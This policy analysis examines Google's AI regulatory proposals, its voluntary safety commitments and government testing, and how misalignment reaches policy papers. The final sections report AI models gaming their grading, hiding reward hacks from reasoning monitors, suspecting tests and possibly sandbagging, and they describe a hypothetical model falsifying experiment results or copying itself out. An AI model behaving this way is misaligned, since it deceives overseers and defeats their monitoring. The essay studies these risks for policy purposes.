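The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in its analysis *AI in every home* that the plan is advisory and has no legal force. Readers can check Google's requests one by one against the plan's full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

Google got most of what it wanted on energy, including faster permits for data centers and improvements to the grid. The White House also supported computing resources for researchers, retraining for workers, a purchasing system that lets agencies choose among several models, and a center for sharing information about AI security threats. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for cyber and CBRN risks. American officials would argue abroad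 for rules that promote innovation.

Google got only part of what it wanted on state laws and exports. The White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, but did not propose a statute to preempt those rules. IAPP described this as going as far as possible without legislation. The White House also planned to promote exports of American AI to allies, while enforcing chip controls more strictly and adding new ones on components of chipmaking equipment. The plan contains nothing on copyright, patent review, a federal privacy law or home-government testing, although President Trump spoke in favor of flexible fair use when he announced it.

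The overlap between Google's requests and the AI Action Plan is poor evidence of Google's influence. Anthropic also said many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, in a statement included in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). The investment firm True Ventures had proposed the information-sharing center by name, according to Carvão and colleagues, while Google had asked more vaguely for "expanded threat sharing".

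The White House went further on risk than Google had in some places. The plan in AGORA would require research institutions that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on voluntary promises. The White House also noted that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposed a research program that Google had not asked for. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead this work on interpretability (the study of models' inner workings), robustness against attack and AI control. Shah and colleagues use "AI control" to mean their second line of defense against misalignment, which assumes training has failed. The White House wanted the research mainly so that the military could rely on AI, but the same work would help detect and contain a misaligned model.

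## Misuse: Google's 2026 proposal for a frontier AI regulator

In its June 2026 white paper, Google proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) that AI companies would fund and a federal agency would supervise. The voluntary tests Google requested in 2025 would not have bound careless developers, but FARO might.

### Washington in June 2026

Google published the white paper on 25 June, near the end of a confusing month for AI companies. At the start of June, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which outlined a light, voluntary review system. Developers would tell the government when a model advanced the state of the art in a sensitive national security area and give officials early access to it.

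Officials treated some developers much more harshly. They used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies thought the measures were excessive for the actual danger, according to 杨's *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's coverage.

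Developers therefore had a commercial reason to want a regulator. A company that has spent heavily on a model needs to know when it can sell it, and a fixed procedure helps with that even if it makes nobody safer. This motive makes Google's proposal weak evidence that the company had become more worried about risk, though it is no objection to the proposal itself.

Google was also joining a debate that others had started. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, around the time that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models.

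### How FARO would work

Google's precedents include FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers. Google says such bodies "write and enforce binding rules on their members" while a government agency supervises them and holds a veto. FINRA can expel a broker, which is a serious penalty because federal law requires most brokers to belong. Google also lists the American Medical Association, a strange choice because doctors don't have to join it and state boards issue their licenses. The difference matters because Google does not say what law would make an AI company join FARO, or what FARO could do to a company that refused.

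A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first, a model could qualify as frontier by meeting the familiar threshold of 10^26 training operations. A chip that performed a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would need nearly four months. FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would then "promptly" replace the threshold with the capability standard for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

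A computing threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows how much computing it has used, but a rival with more efficient methods could build an equally dangerous model and stay below the threshold. A capability standard would cover that rival only if somebody tested its model, and Google does not say who would test the models of a company that had not yet joined.

Each member would publish its own safety framework, as DeepMind already does. It would have to define tiers of risk and a response to each, protect unreleased model weights, plan for critical incidents and set up internal oversight. Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, the company would formally declare ("attest") to FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. If the model went beyond earlier models in a sensitive area, the company would also give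 the government early access, as in the executive order.

Once a year, an independent auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether its model was safe. Google calls these audits "procedural". Google wants three protections for companies: auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to findings and plan corrections before a report became final, and the final report would go to FARO in confidence. After FARO had adopted technical benchmarks, it could require "substantive" audits of the models themselves.

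The board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not specify the proportions. The supervising agency could be the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. Google also hopes other governments would automatically accept a model that FARO had verified, which revives its 2025 idea of having a developer's home government do the testing.

Google does not make clear how much of this would be compulsory. It compares FARO to bodies with binding rules, but it writes that labs "could" contract with auditors, and Walker (2026) called the audits "voluntary" in his announcement. So Google accepts the principle of a regulator with power over its members but leaves most of the obligations to be decided later.

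### One model's path through FARO

Suppose a company called Tallis finishes training its first large model in March, using 3 × 10^26 operations. It joins FARO and publishes a framework in which it promises to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. If a model scores above a certain level, Tallis will add filters and watch for suspicious users.

In April the model scores above that level. Tallis adds the filters and sends FARO its attestation. FARO has no benchmarks yet, so it takes the company's word and doesn't run the model itself. The model is also unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so Tallis lets a national security agency try it, and the agency is alarmed by the results. Google's plan includes no procedure for this situation, so officials would have to look for another law to stop the release, much as they did with Anthropic.

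Suppose they find none, and Tallis releases the model in May. In November an auditor discovers that staff ran the biology test on an early version, before a final round of training that made the model more capable. Tallis repeats the test, gets a much worse result, and writes a plan to strengthen its filters. The auditor sends FARO a final report that includes the plan. Customers have been using the model for six months by then, and they may never hear about the error.

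Even so, Tallis is more careful than it would have been on its own. It might otherwise have run no biology test, and it would not have made a formal statement that later proved false. A regulator can act on a false statement if it has been given the power to do so.

### Why the plan suits misuse

The capability standard and most of FARO's other measures are based on concerns about misuse. The rules on model weights guard against theft, and early access gives security agencies time to prepare for new hacking tools. The attestation is due just before public release, which is a sensible time to check for misuse risks because few people outside the company can abuse a model before then unless they steal it.

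It often comes too late for misalignment, which can do damage during internal use. A developer could cover internal use in its own framework, as DeepMind does, and an auditor would then hold the developer to those commitments. But Google asks only that frameworks contain tiers of risk. It doesn't list the risks, so another developer could leave out misalignment and still pass its audit.

Google also splits AI policy between FARO, which would handle the national security risks of frontier models, and existing laws, which would, with some changes, cover the social and economic effects of everyday AI. Mistakes and job losses mostly fall in the second part. Competition that leads frontier companies to cut back on safety doesn't clearly fit either part, although Google briefly mentions that FARO could address "coordination problems" in the industry.

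### Hassabis's stronger version

Hassabis published his essay nineteen days after the white paper. He also wanted a federally overseen, industry-funded body modeled on FINRA, but with many more responsibilities than the white paper proposed.

| | Google's FARO | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with 10^26 operations, later of models that help with cyberattacks or CBRN weapons | Developers of models that reach set scores on regularly updated benchmarks |
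| Before release | The company attests that it followed its framework | The company shares the model up to 30 days ahead |
| Who examines the model | The company, and later perhaps an auditor | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| What the tests cover | Cyber and CBRN | Cyber, biological and other severe threats, attempts to bypass safeguards, and deception |
| If a model fails | Not specified | No release in the US, once the tests are compulsory |
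| Open and foreign models | Not discussed | Covered |
| Slowing development | Not discussed | Possible if the danger is serious enough |

In the Tallis example, outsiders would probably have found the error in April, because under Hassabis's plan they would have tested the model itself. Hassabis also wants the body to develop tests that companies never see in advance. A company that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them without making it any safer. But the voluntary rules set a period of "up to" 30 days, so a company could comply by handing over its model just three days before release.

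The tests for deception go beyond misuse, since they are meant to detect a model that works against the people in charge of it. The possible slowdown, which Hassabis would have the body coordinate among the leading labs, also goes beyond misuse. Rival companies that agreed privately to slow down might face antitrust suits, so they would probably want government backing for any such agreement.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most of the board to be independent and hoped the body would start work before the end of 2026. He had already briefed the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX publicly praised the plan, according to 杨.

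Hassabis also warned that within 18 months, openly available models might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities, beyond any government's control. His plan would only partly prevent this. The United States can keep a model that fails its tests out of American products, but it would struggle to stop someone from downloading the weights from a server abroad. An international agreement might stop such downloads, and Hassabis presents the American body as a first step toward shared international standards.

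Google's white paper asks for no compulsory pass, deception tests or slowdown, so these remain Hassabis's own proposals.

### Objections to a FINRA for AI

Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* criticizes Google's split between frontier and everyday AI as a form of power, because it defines for lawmakers which harms deserve a special regulator and which can stay with existing law. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes that nobody will trust a few AI companies to define safety and judge themselves by their own definition. He expects that companies left alone would measure only three things: whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyber, biology and chemistry, and how controllable it is. Google's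 standard for membership is even narrower because it considers only dangerous capabilities.

Google replies that the two kinds of AI pose different risks and need different rules. This is a good reason not to put every chatbot under a national security regulator, but it doesn't explain why the special regulator should start with only cyber and CBRN risks, when DeepMind's own framework also has thresholds for manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

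Industry funding is a more familiar worry. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler questions whether AI labs will make decisions in the public interest. FINRA is a less reassuring precedent than it looks, because it has thousands of members and, as Nguyen notes, public-interest directors who can check the influence of a few large firms, while FARO might begin with half a dozen members. Each would pay a large share of FARO's budget, giving it good reason to keep them all happy.

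Google answers that industry money would let FARO pay market salaries and attract experts, that some directors would be independent, and that a federal agency would have final authority. The point about salaries is a good reason to charge the companies, since a regulator that can't understand the models is of little use. The case for giving them directors is weaker, because industry can pay for a regulator without helping to run it. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, for example, and the companies have no seats on a governing board.

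The confidential audit reports raise a similar problem. Google defends the secrecy with much the same argument it made against mandatory disclosure in 2025, that publication could help attackers and expose trade secrets. But a regulator could publish a summary without helping attackers or competitors, or at least name the companies that failed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of public companies and is one of Google's own precedents, goes further. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year, then publishes them if the firm has not fixed the problems. FARO could copy this rule, which would give a company like Tallis a reason to strengthen its filters quickly.

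The standards may also be weak. A procedural audit can reward a company for promising little, since a lab that promises two tests and runs both passes, while one that promises ten and runs nine fails. The standard for membership is also vague, because a model must "meaningfully" help with a cyberattack, and the people who interpret that word may work for a body that the labs fund. Google presents the procedural audits as a temporary measure until better benchmarks exist, which is reasonable, since a regulator can't enforce a technical standard that nobody has written. But Google gives no deadline, and the companies have little reason to hurry. A law could solve this by setting a date after which a government agency would write the standards if FARO had not.

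### What Washington did with the idea

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The new body would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also supervises FINRA. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers, but the order did not win enough support inside the administration.

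Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then planned their own standards body. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. It would borrow from FINRA but have no government oversight, and nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

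Google had asked for federal oversight, but the government had not provided it. A private body could start work immediately and come under a federal agency later. Until then, though, no federal agency could overrule the regulator, and that power was Google's best answer to critics of industry funding. The new plan also does nothing about a careless developer that chooses not to join.

According to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), Google and five other companies signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September. The companies promised independent audits and stronger internal controls, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly and set standards, which Nguyen took as a sign that the White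 House would let them form their own regulator. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force carrying out the accord, and he knows industry-run regulation well because he used to chair the SEC.

In early December the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The commitment is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Google has accepted the outside audits it proposed in June, but there is no FARO to set the rules for them.

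Congress was moving toward something stricter. By 4 December it had three serious proposals for frontier AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, which is closer to Amodei's plan than to Google's. They differ in who would examine the models:

- Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to verify models, and sets no binding federal safety standards.
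- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organizations, but a developer would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, internal or external.

FRONTIER and MONITOR keep one element of FARO, the private examiner, and place it under a public regulator. SAFE does not use private examiners. It would test models before companies use them internally, a period that Google's plan does not cover. It would also allow limits on how fast a company's models improve, which Hashim and colleagues consider its most important feature.

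These bills could finally show whether Google's support for a frontier regulator extends to backing actual legislation, but SAFE and MONITOR appeared only that week, so it is too early to judge the company on them. FRONTIER would be the easiest for Google to support because it is the least prescriptive of the three. Supporting SAFE would mean accepting government staff inside Google's laboratories and a Commerce Secretary who could stop a release. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

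## Voluntary commitments and testing by government institutes

Google already lets government staff test its models, although no law requires it to. It does so under promises it made at the White House in 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and under later agreements with two government institutes. Nobody can fine Google for breaking these promises, so its record of keeping them is evidence of what voluntary rules achieve.

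### What Google promised

In July 2023, Google and six other companies agreed to the eight commitments listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). One was to test models with internal and external red teams, "drawing on independent domain experts", for every major public release. Another was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", including the results of safety tests. The companies could omit results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

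The red teams were to examine biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the model's use of tools, its ability to copy itself, and social harms such as bias. Most of these concern misuse, though a model's ability to copy itself is mainly a concern if the model is misaligned. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues.

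In May 2024, Google and 15 other companies made a second set of promises in Seoul. The main paragraphs appear in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024):

- Paragraph I: companies will assess a model's risks at every stage, including "before deploying that model or system". They should consider results from "internal and external evaluations as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators or their home governments.
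- Paragraph IV: in the extreme, they will "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks they cannot keep below thresholds set in advance.
- Paragraph VII: they will be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They should still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.
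- Paragraph VIII: they will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks.

A company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered, so Google's is the United States government, even though DeepMind is based in London. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Google had already met this promise by announcing its Frontier Safety Framework four days before making it.

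Neither set of promises gives a deadline for publishing test results. "As appropriate" leaves each company to decide when it needs outside evaluators.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Google asked governments to encourage model cards, but twelve days later it released its most capable model without one.

- 25 March 2025: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model. Within days it had opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME.
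- 2 April: A spokesperson said Google had tested the model internally before release and that a report was coming.
- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental.
- 9 April: Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google had not answered when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.
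- 16 April: Google published a short model card, 22 days after release.
- 28 April: Google expanded the card to 17 pages, with results on dangerous capabilities. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.
- 29 August: The campaign group PauseAI UK published a letter of complaint from 60 British parliamentarians. Google then named some of its testers.

PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and say who had tested each model and when. Its signatories came from more than ten parties and included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

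According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said the UK institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

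### Did Google break its word?

The table compares the promises with what Google did.

| Promise | What Google did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use outside experts to test major releases (White House) | Used outside testers, but did not say when most of them had the model | Probably kept |
| Report on significant public releases, with safety results (White House) | Published a first card after 22 days and results on dangerous capabilities after 34 | Kept late, with no deadline to miss |
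| Assess risks before deployment (Seoul, I) | Said it had tested the model internally before release | Unproven |
| Consider outside evaluations as appropriate (Seoul, I) | Gave the UK institute the model after release | No clear breach |
| Explain how governments and other outsiders take part (Seoul, VIII) | Confirmed the UK institute's role after five months | Broken until August |

Google's argument that the release was experimental is weak. The White House commitments cover "public releases" and have no exception for experiments. Google had announced that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap", which is hard to reconcile with a limited trial. It was also advertising that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its rivals on standard benchmarks, so it could not easily argue that the model was too weak for the commitments to apply.

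It is harder to tell whether Google finished assessing the risks before release. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested that the first model card might be thin because Google had not completed its tests or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until a model was fully released, according to Fortune.

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed tests under the company's Frontier Safety Framework among the work done "prior to release", but gave no results from them. The version updated on 9 May omits "prior to release" from the same passage. The change may mean nothing, because the new card covered two versions of the model.

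The updated card also explains why Google might have felt safe releasing the model before it had every result. Google sets alert thresholds well below its critical capability levels. If one model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that models built before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. It wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. This was correct, but the new model passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, so Google had a smaller safety margin there than before. The Seoul promise was to assess "that model", and an earlier model's results are a poor substitute when abilities are rising quickly.

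The parliamentarians claimed more about outside testing than the wording supports. They described a promise to test models "before deploying" them, with input from independent evaluators as appropriate. In the original, "before deploying" applies to the company's own assessment, and a later sentence says the company *should* consider outside results. A company could give a model to the UK institute after release without breaking that sentence. PauseAI was more careful in its background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I.

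The parliamentarians were right about paragraph VIII. The words "if at all" mean that a company could comply by admitting that no government had tested its model. Google only had to answer truthfully, which it could have done without revealing a trade secret or helping an attacker. Reporters asked in April, and Google confirmed the UK institute's role in August. Google's best defense is that paragraph VIII sets no deadline, but the commitment would mean very little if a company could wait indefinitely to explain.

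Other companies were also slow. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool. xAI, which had also signed in Seoul, released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report for it by the end of August, according to TIME. Because Google's delay was fairly ordinary, there is reason to doubt the commitments as well as Google.

Google had done better than most companies until then. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. Google scored 76.7%, behind only OpenAI and Anthropic, and the average for the 16 companies was 53%. A "no" meant the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept a promise without publicizing it would score the same as one that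 ignored it.

Wang and colleagues gave Google no credit for sharing information with government. They gave credit only to OpenAI and Anthropic, because those companies had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Google had already given earlier Gemini models to the British institute, so the result reflects what Wang and colleagues counted as evidence as well as what Google did.

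### How government testing works

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government, founded in November 2023. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI does similar work for the US Commerce Department, emphasizing national security. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

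Both institutes depend on companies for access, and companies have sometimes been slow to give it. At the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, four developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

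Testers learn most when they can examine a model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose an evaluator asks a model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses. The model may be unable to give useful instructions, or it may be able to but have been trained to refuse. If a version without safeguards gives expert instructions, then the refusals are keeping dangerous information from users, and a thief who stole the weights would have a dangerous tool. The evaluator can then measure how much effort it takes to get past the refusals in the ordinary version. Under CAISI's agreements, developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

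Testing is also less useful after a model's release. Gemini runs on Google's own servers, so Google can still add filters or withdraw the model if testers find a problem, but by then an attacker may have had several weeks to exploit it. For a model whose weights anyone can download, testing after release comes too late to prevent much harm, because nobody can recall the copies.

Neither institute can stop a release if a model does badly in testing. The developer decides what to do, using thresholds it wrote itself. The Seoul promise is to hold back a model with intolerable risks, but the developer also judges whether its safeguards have made those risks tolerable. Officials may have other powers, such as issuing export-control orders, as they did against Anthropic in June 2026.

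### Google's agreements with the two institutes

Google DeepMind has worked with the British institute since it opened. On 11 December 2025, they extended their partnership to cover research as well as testing, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). Google would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two would publish findings together.

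They chose three topics. The first was how to monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help people catch a misaligned model. The second was how AI affects users' wellbeing even when it follows instructions correctly. The third was AI's long-term effects on jobs, which are part of structural risk, and they would simulate real work tasks to help predict them. The partnership covers more of DeepMind's taxonomy than Google's March 2025 submission did, perhaps because a research project doesn't commit Google to any particular policy.

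The American agreement came later, on 5 May 2026, when CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Google had asked for testing by companies' home governments almost 14 months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

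Google has also published little of what outside testers find. In the updated card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google wrote that outsiders had tested the model for CBRN risks, but it reported only its own results. This left a gap on chemical weapons, because Google's experts had asked the model open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear dangers but not chemical ones. The outside testers did cover chemistry, but the only chemistry results in the card came from multiple-choice questions, which are better at measuring what a model knows than how much it could help someone through a long and difficult process.

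By December 2025 Google was more open about who tested its models. Isaac and Larter listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the testers of its latest models, including Gemini 3. This met part of the parliamentarians' third demand, but the announcement does not give the dates of each test, which they had also asked for. To judge whether the testing made a difference, readers would also need the findings and an account of anything Google changed because of them.

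### Support for testing and support for a legal duty

Google's record is good evidence that it supports voluntary testing, especially for misuse, but much weaker evidence that it would support a law. When the Biden administration published the 2023 commitments, it called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. The companies agreed only to keep their promises until regulation arrived, and did not ask for regulation.

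A law could impose any of at least three duties: to publish test results, to let the government test a model, or to pass a test before release. Google could reasonably accept one and oppose another. It has argued against disclosure rules it considers overbroad, and its 2026 white paper leaves unclear whether early government access would be compulsory. Only Hassabis, in his own essay, has proposed requiring models to pass a test before release.

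There are good arguments for keeping testing voluntary. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different methods and follow similar practices in countries with different laws. A company may also be more open with testers who cannot punish it. Google takes little commercial risk in giving CAISI a model without safeguards if the worst outcome is an embarrassing report. If the report could block a product, Google's lawyers would probably want a say in what the testers received.

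This last argument applies mainly to requiring models to pass a test. It is a poor reason to oppose a duty to publish, which would have settled most of the Gemini dispute. A law could have defined a public release, set a deadline for the safety report and required Google to say which governments had tested the model. Google had its results ready within 34 days and could have named its testers in a sentence, so complying would have taken little effort. Bankston similarly told Nolan and Kahn at the time that lawmakers should enforce transparency requirements "that the companies can't shirk".

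A duty to submit models for testing would cost more, but it would reach developers that never volunteer. Britain came close to imposing one. Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. TIME reported that by February 2025 the government had delayed its plans for AI regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. When the parliamentarians wrote to Hassabis that August, they could appeal only to promises, and there was no British bill on safety testing for Google to support or oppose.

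## Misalignment: what reaches the policy papers

Shah and colleagues worry more about deceptive alignment than about any other risk, but Google doesn't mention it in either of its two main policy papers, the March 2025 submission and the June 2026 white paper. The word "misalignment" doesn't appear in either paper. A company can describe a risk without using the researchers' word for it, so the table also tracks some related ideas and compares the two papers with Hassabis's essay.

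| Term or idea | Submission, March 2025 | White paper, June 2026 | Hassabis's essay, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Absent | Absent | The word is absent, but the idea is present |
| Deception | Absent | Misleading images and video | "Signs of deception" in AI agents |
| Control | Export controls, and which company controls a step | Control over personal data and website content | Keeping control of AI systems that improve themselves |
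| Human oversight | A subject for developers' documentation | A safeguard in decisions about employment | Absent |
| A model's written reasoning | Absent | Absent | People should be able to read it |

The two mentions of human oversight come closest to addressing misalignment. In the submission, Google wanted developers to document "mechanisms for human oversight" so that their customers could comply with regulations. In the white paper, Google wants people to oversee important decisions about workers' jobs. Both would help against an AI system that makes an honest error, but less against one that hides what it is doing, because the overseer may see only what the system shows.

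Google also wants FARO to keep standards for "building, testing, and deploying" advanced AI, a scope broad enough for FARO's board to include misalignment if it chose to. The white paper itself does not describe the risk of misalignment, but it links to version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which contains a threshold for it.

Google has named this risk elsewhere when addressing governments. In a transparency report on a website of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, Google explains that its Framework has one set of thresholds for misuse and another for deceptive alignment. Google therefore passes the naming test, but only narrowly, because it was describing its own rules and did not ask the OECD's members to do anything.

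### What Hassabis adds

Hassabis is much more direct. He expects developers to need strong safeguards "to maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems", meaning AI that acts on its own and helps build better versions of itself. Besides the tests for deception, he wants the testing body to check that models write out their reasoning in a form people can read.

His remedy doesn't fully address this danger, because a system that improves itself does so inside the company, and laboratories would hand over their models no more than 30 days before release. By then a model might have spent months writing its developer's code and helping to design its successor. Only the coordinated slowdown would restrict development.

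A model may also pass a test for deception because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that its Mythos model privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The suspicion was most common in the scenarios most relevant here, such as those about resisting shutdown. The institute concludes that developers and governments should rely less on pre-release tests. It favors releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents well and making developers renew their authorization.

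### Where a misuse threshold misses misalignment

FARO's capability standard would cover only cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Suppose a company trains a model to run its AI experiments and never releases it. During training, the model earns higher scores when its experiments succeed, so it learns to report failures as successes. Engineers then spend a year building new models based on those false results. The company would probably belong to FARO, since Google ties membership to developing a frontier model, whether or not the company releases it. But the company would not have to attest to anything, because Google asks for the attestation only before a release.

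One of Google's proposals would require developers to protect unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer". Google presents this as a cybersecurity measure, but effective protection would also hinder a misaligned internal model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer.

The internal-use gap already matters for Google, because Gemini 4 Argon was automating parts of AI research while the company withheld it from the public. Google doesn't define "releasing" in the white paper, so it is unclear whether giving a model to a few selected customers would require an attestation.

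A model can also stay below the capability threshold because it knows little about weapons. A developer might remove texts on virology and hacking from the training data of a model that will manage a bank's payments. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it doesn't make the model's aims more reliable. FARO's initial threshold of 10^26 training operations would still cover the model if its training used that many, but the capability standard Google wants instead would not. The change would therefore make the threshold more accurate for misuse but less useful for misalignment.

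How much this matters depends on how often one of the two dangers occurs without the other. A model that could escape from its developer's computers would probably be good at hacking, so the cyber part of the standard would cover it. But a model doesn't need to be good at hacking to falsify its results or quietly favor the wrong payments.

Capability tests also depend on the model answering as well as it can. A misaligned model that recognized a biology test could give poor answers on purpose and stay under a threshold meant for misuse. Google addresses this possibility in a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in the CBRN part of its Argon report. FARO would therefore need some assurance about misalignment even if misuse were its only concern.

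### Google's evidence from 2026

Google writes at length about misalignment in reports on its own models. The Argon report has 42 pages on misuse and more than 30 on loss of control, including an assessment of whether the model games its instructions, cheats or oversteps its limits. Dragan and Popa (2026) report fairly reassuring main results in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

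Google also described an accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Gemini models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets a monitor look for signs of *reward hacking*, where a model takes a shortcut to a high score. A programming model might, for example, rewrite a test so that its faulty code passes. Google had meant to penalize shortcuts, but in this run the penalty also fell on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the report:

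- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who relied on the reasoning to catch hacks would have missed about one in nine at the start of training and more than one in three by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

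This was one small run, and a model that takes shortcuts is far from one that plots against its developer. The omissions need not have been deliberate, since training rewarded the model for leaving the hacks out. But the accident shows how easily a developer can lose some of its best evidence of misalignment. It also exposes a problem with Hassabis's check for readable reasoning, because a model trained this way could write clear English and still leave out the part a monitor needs.

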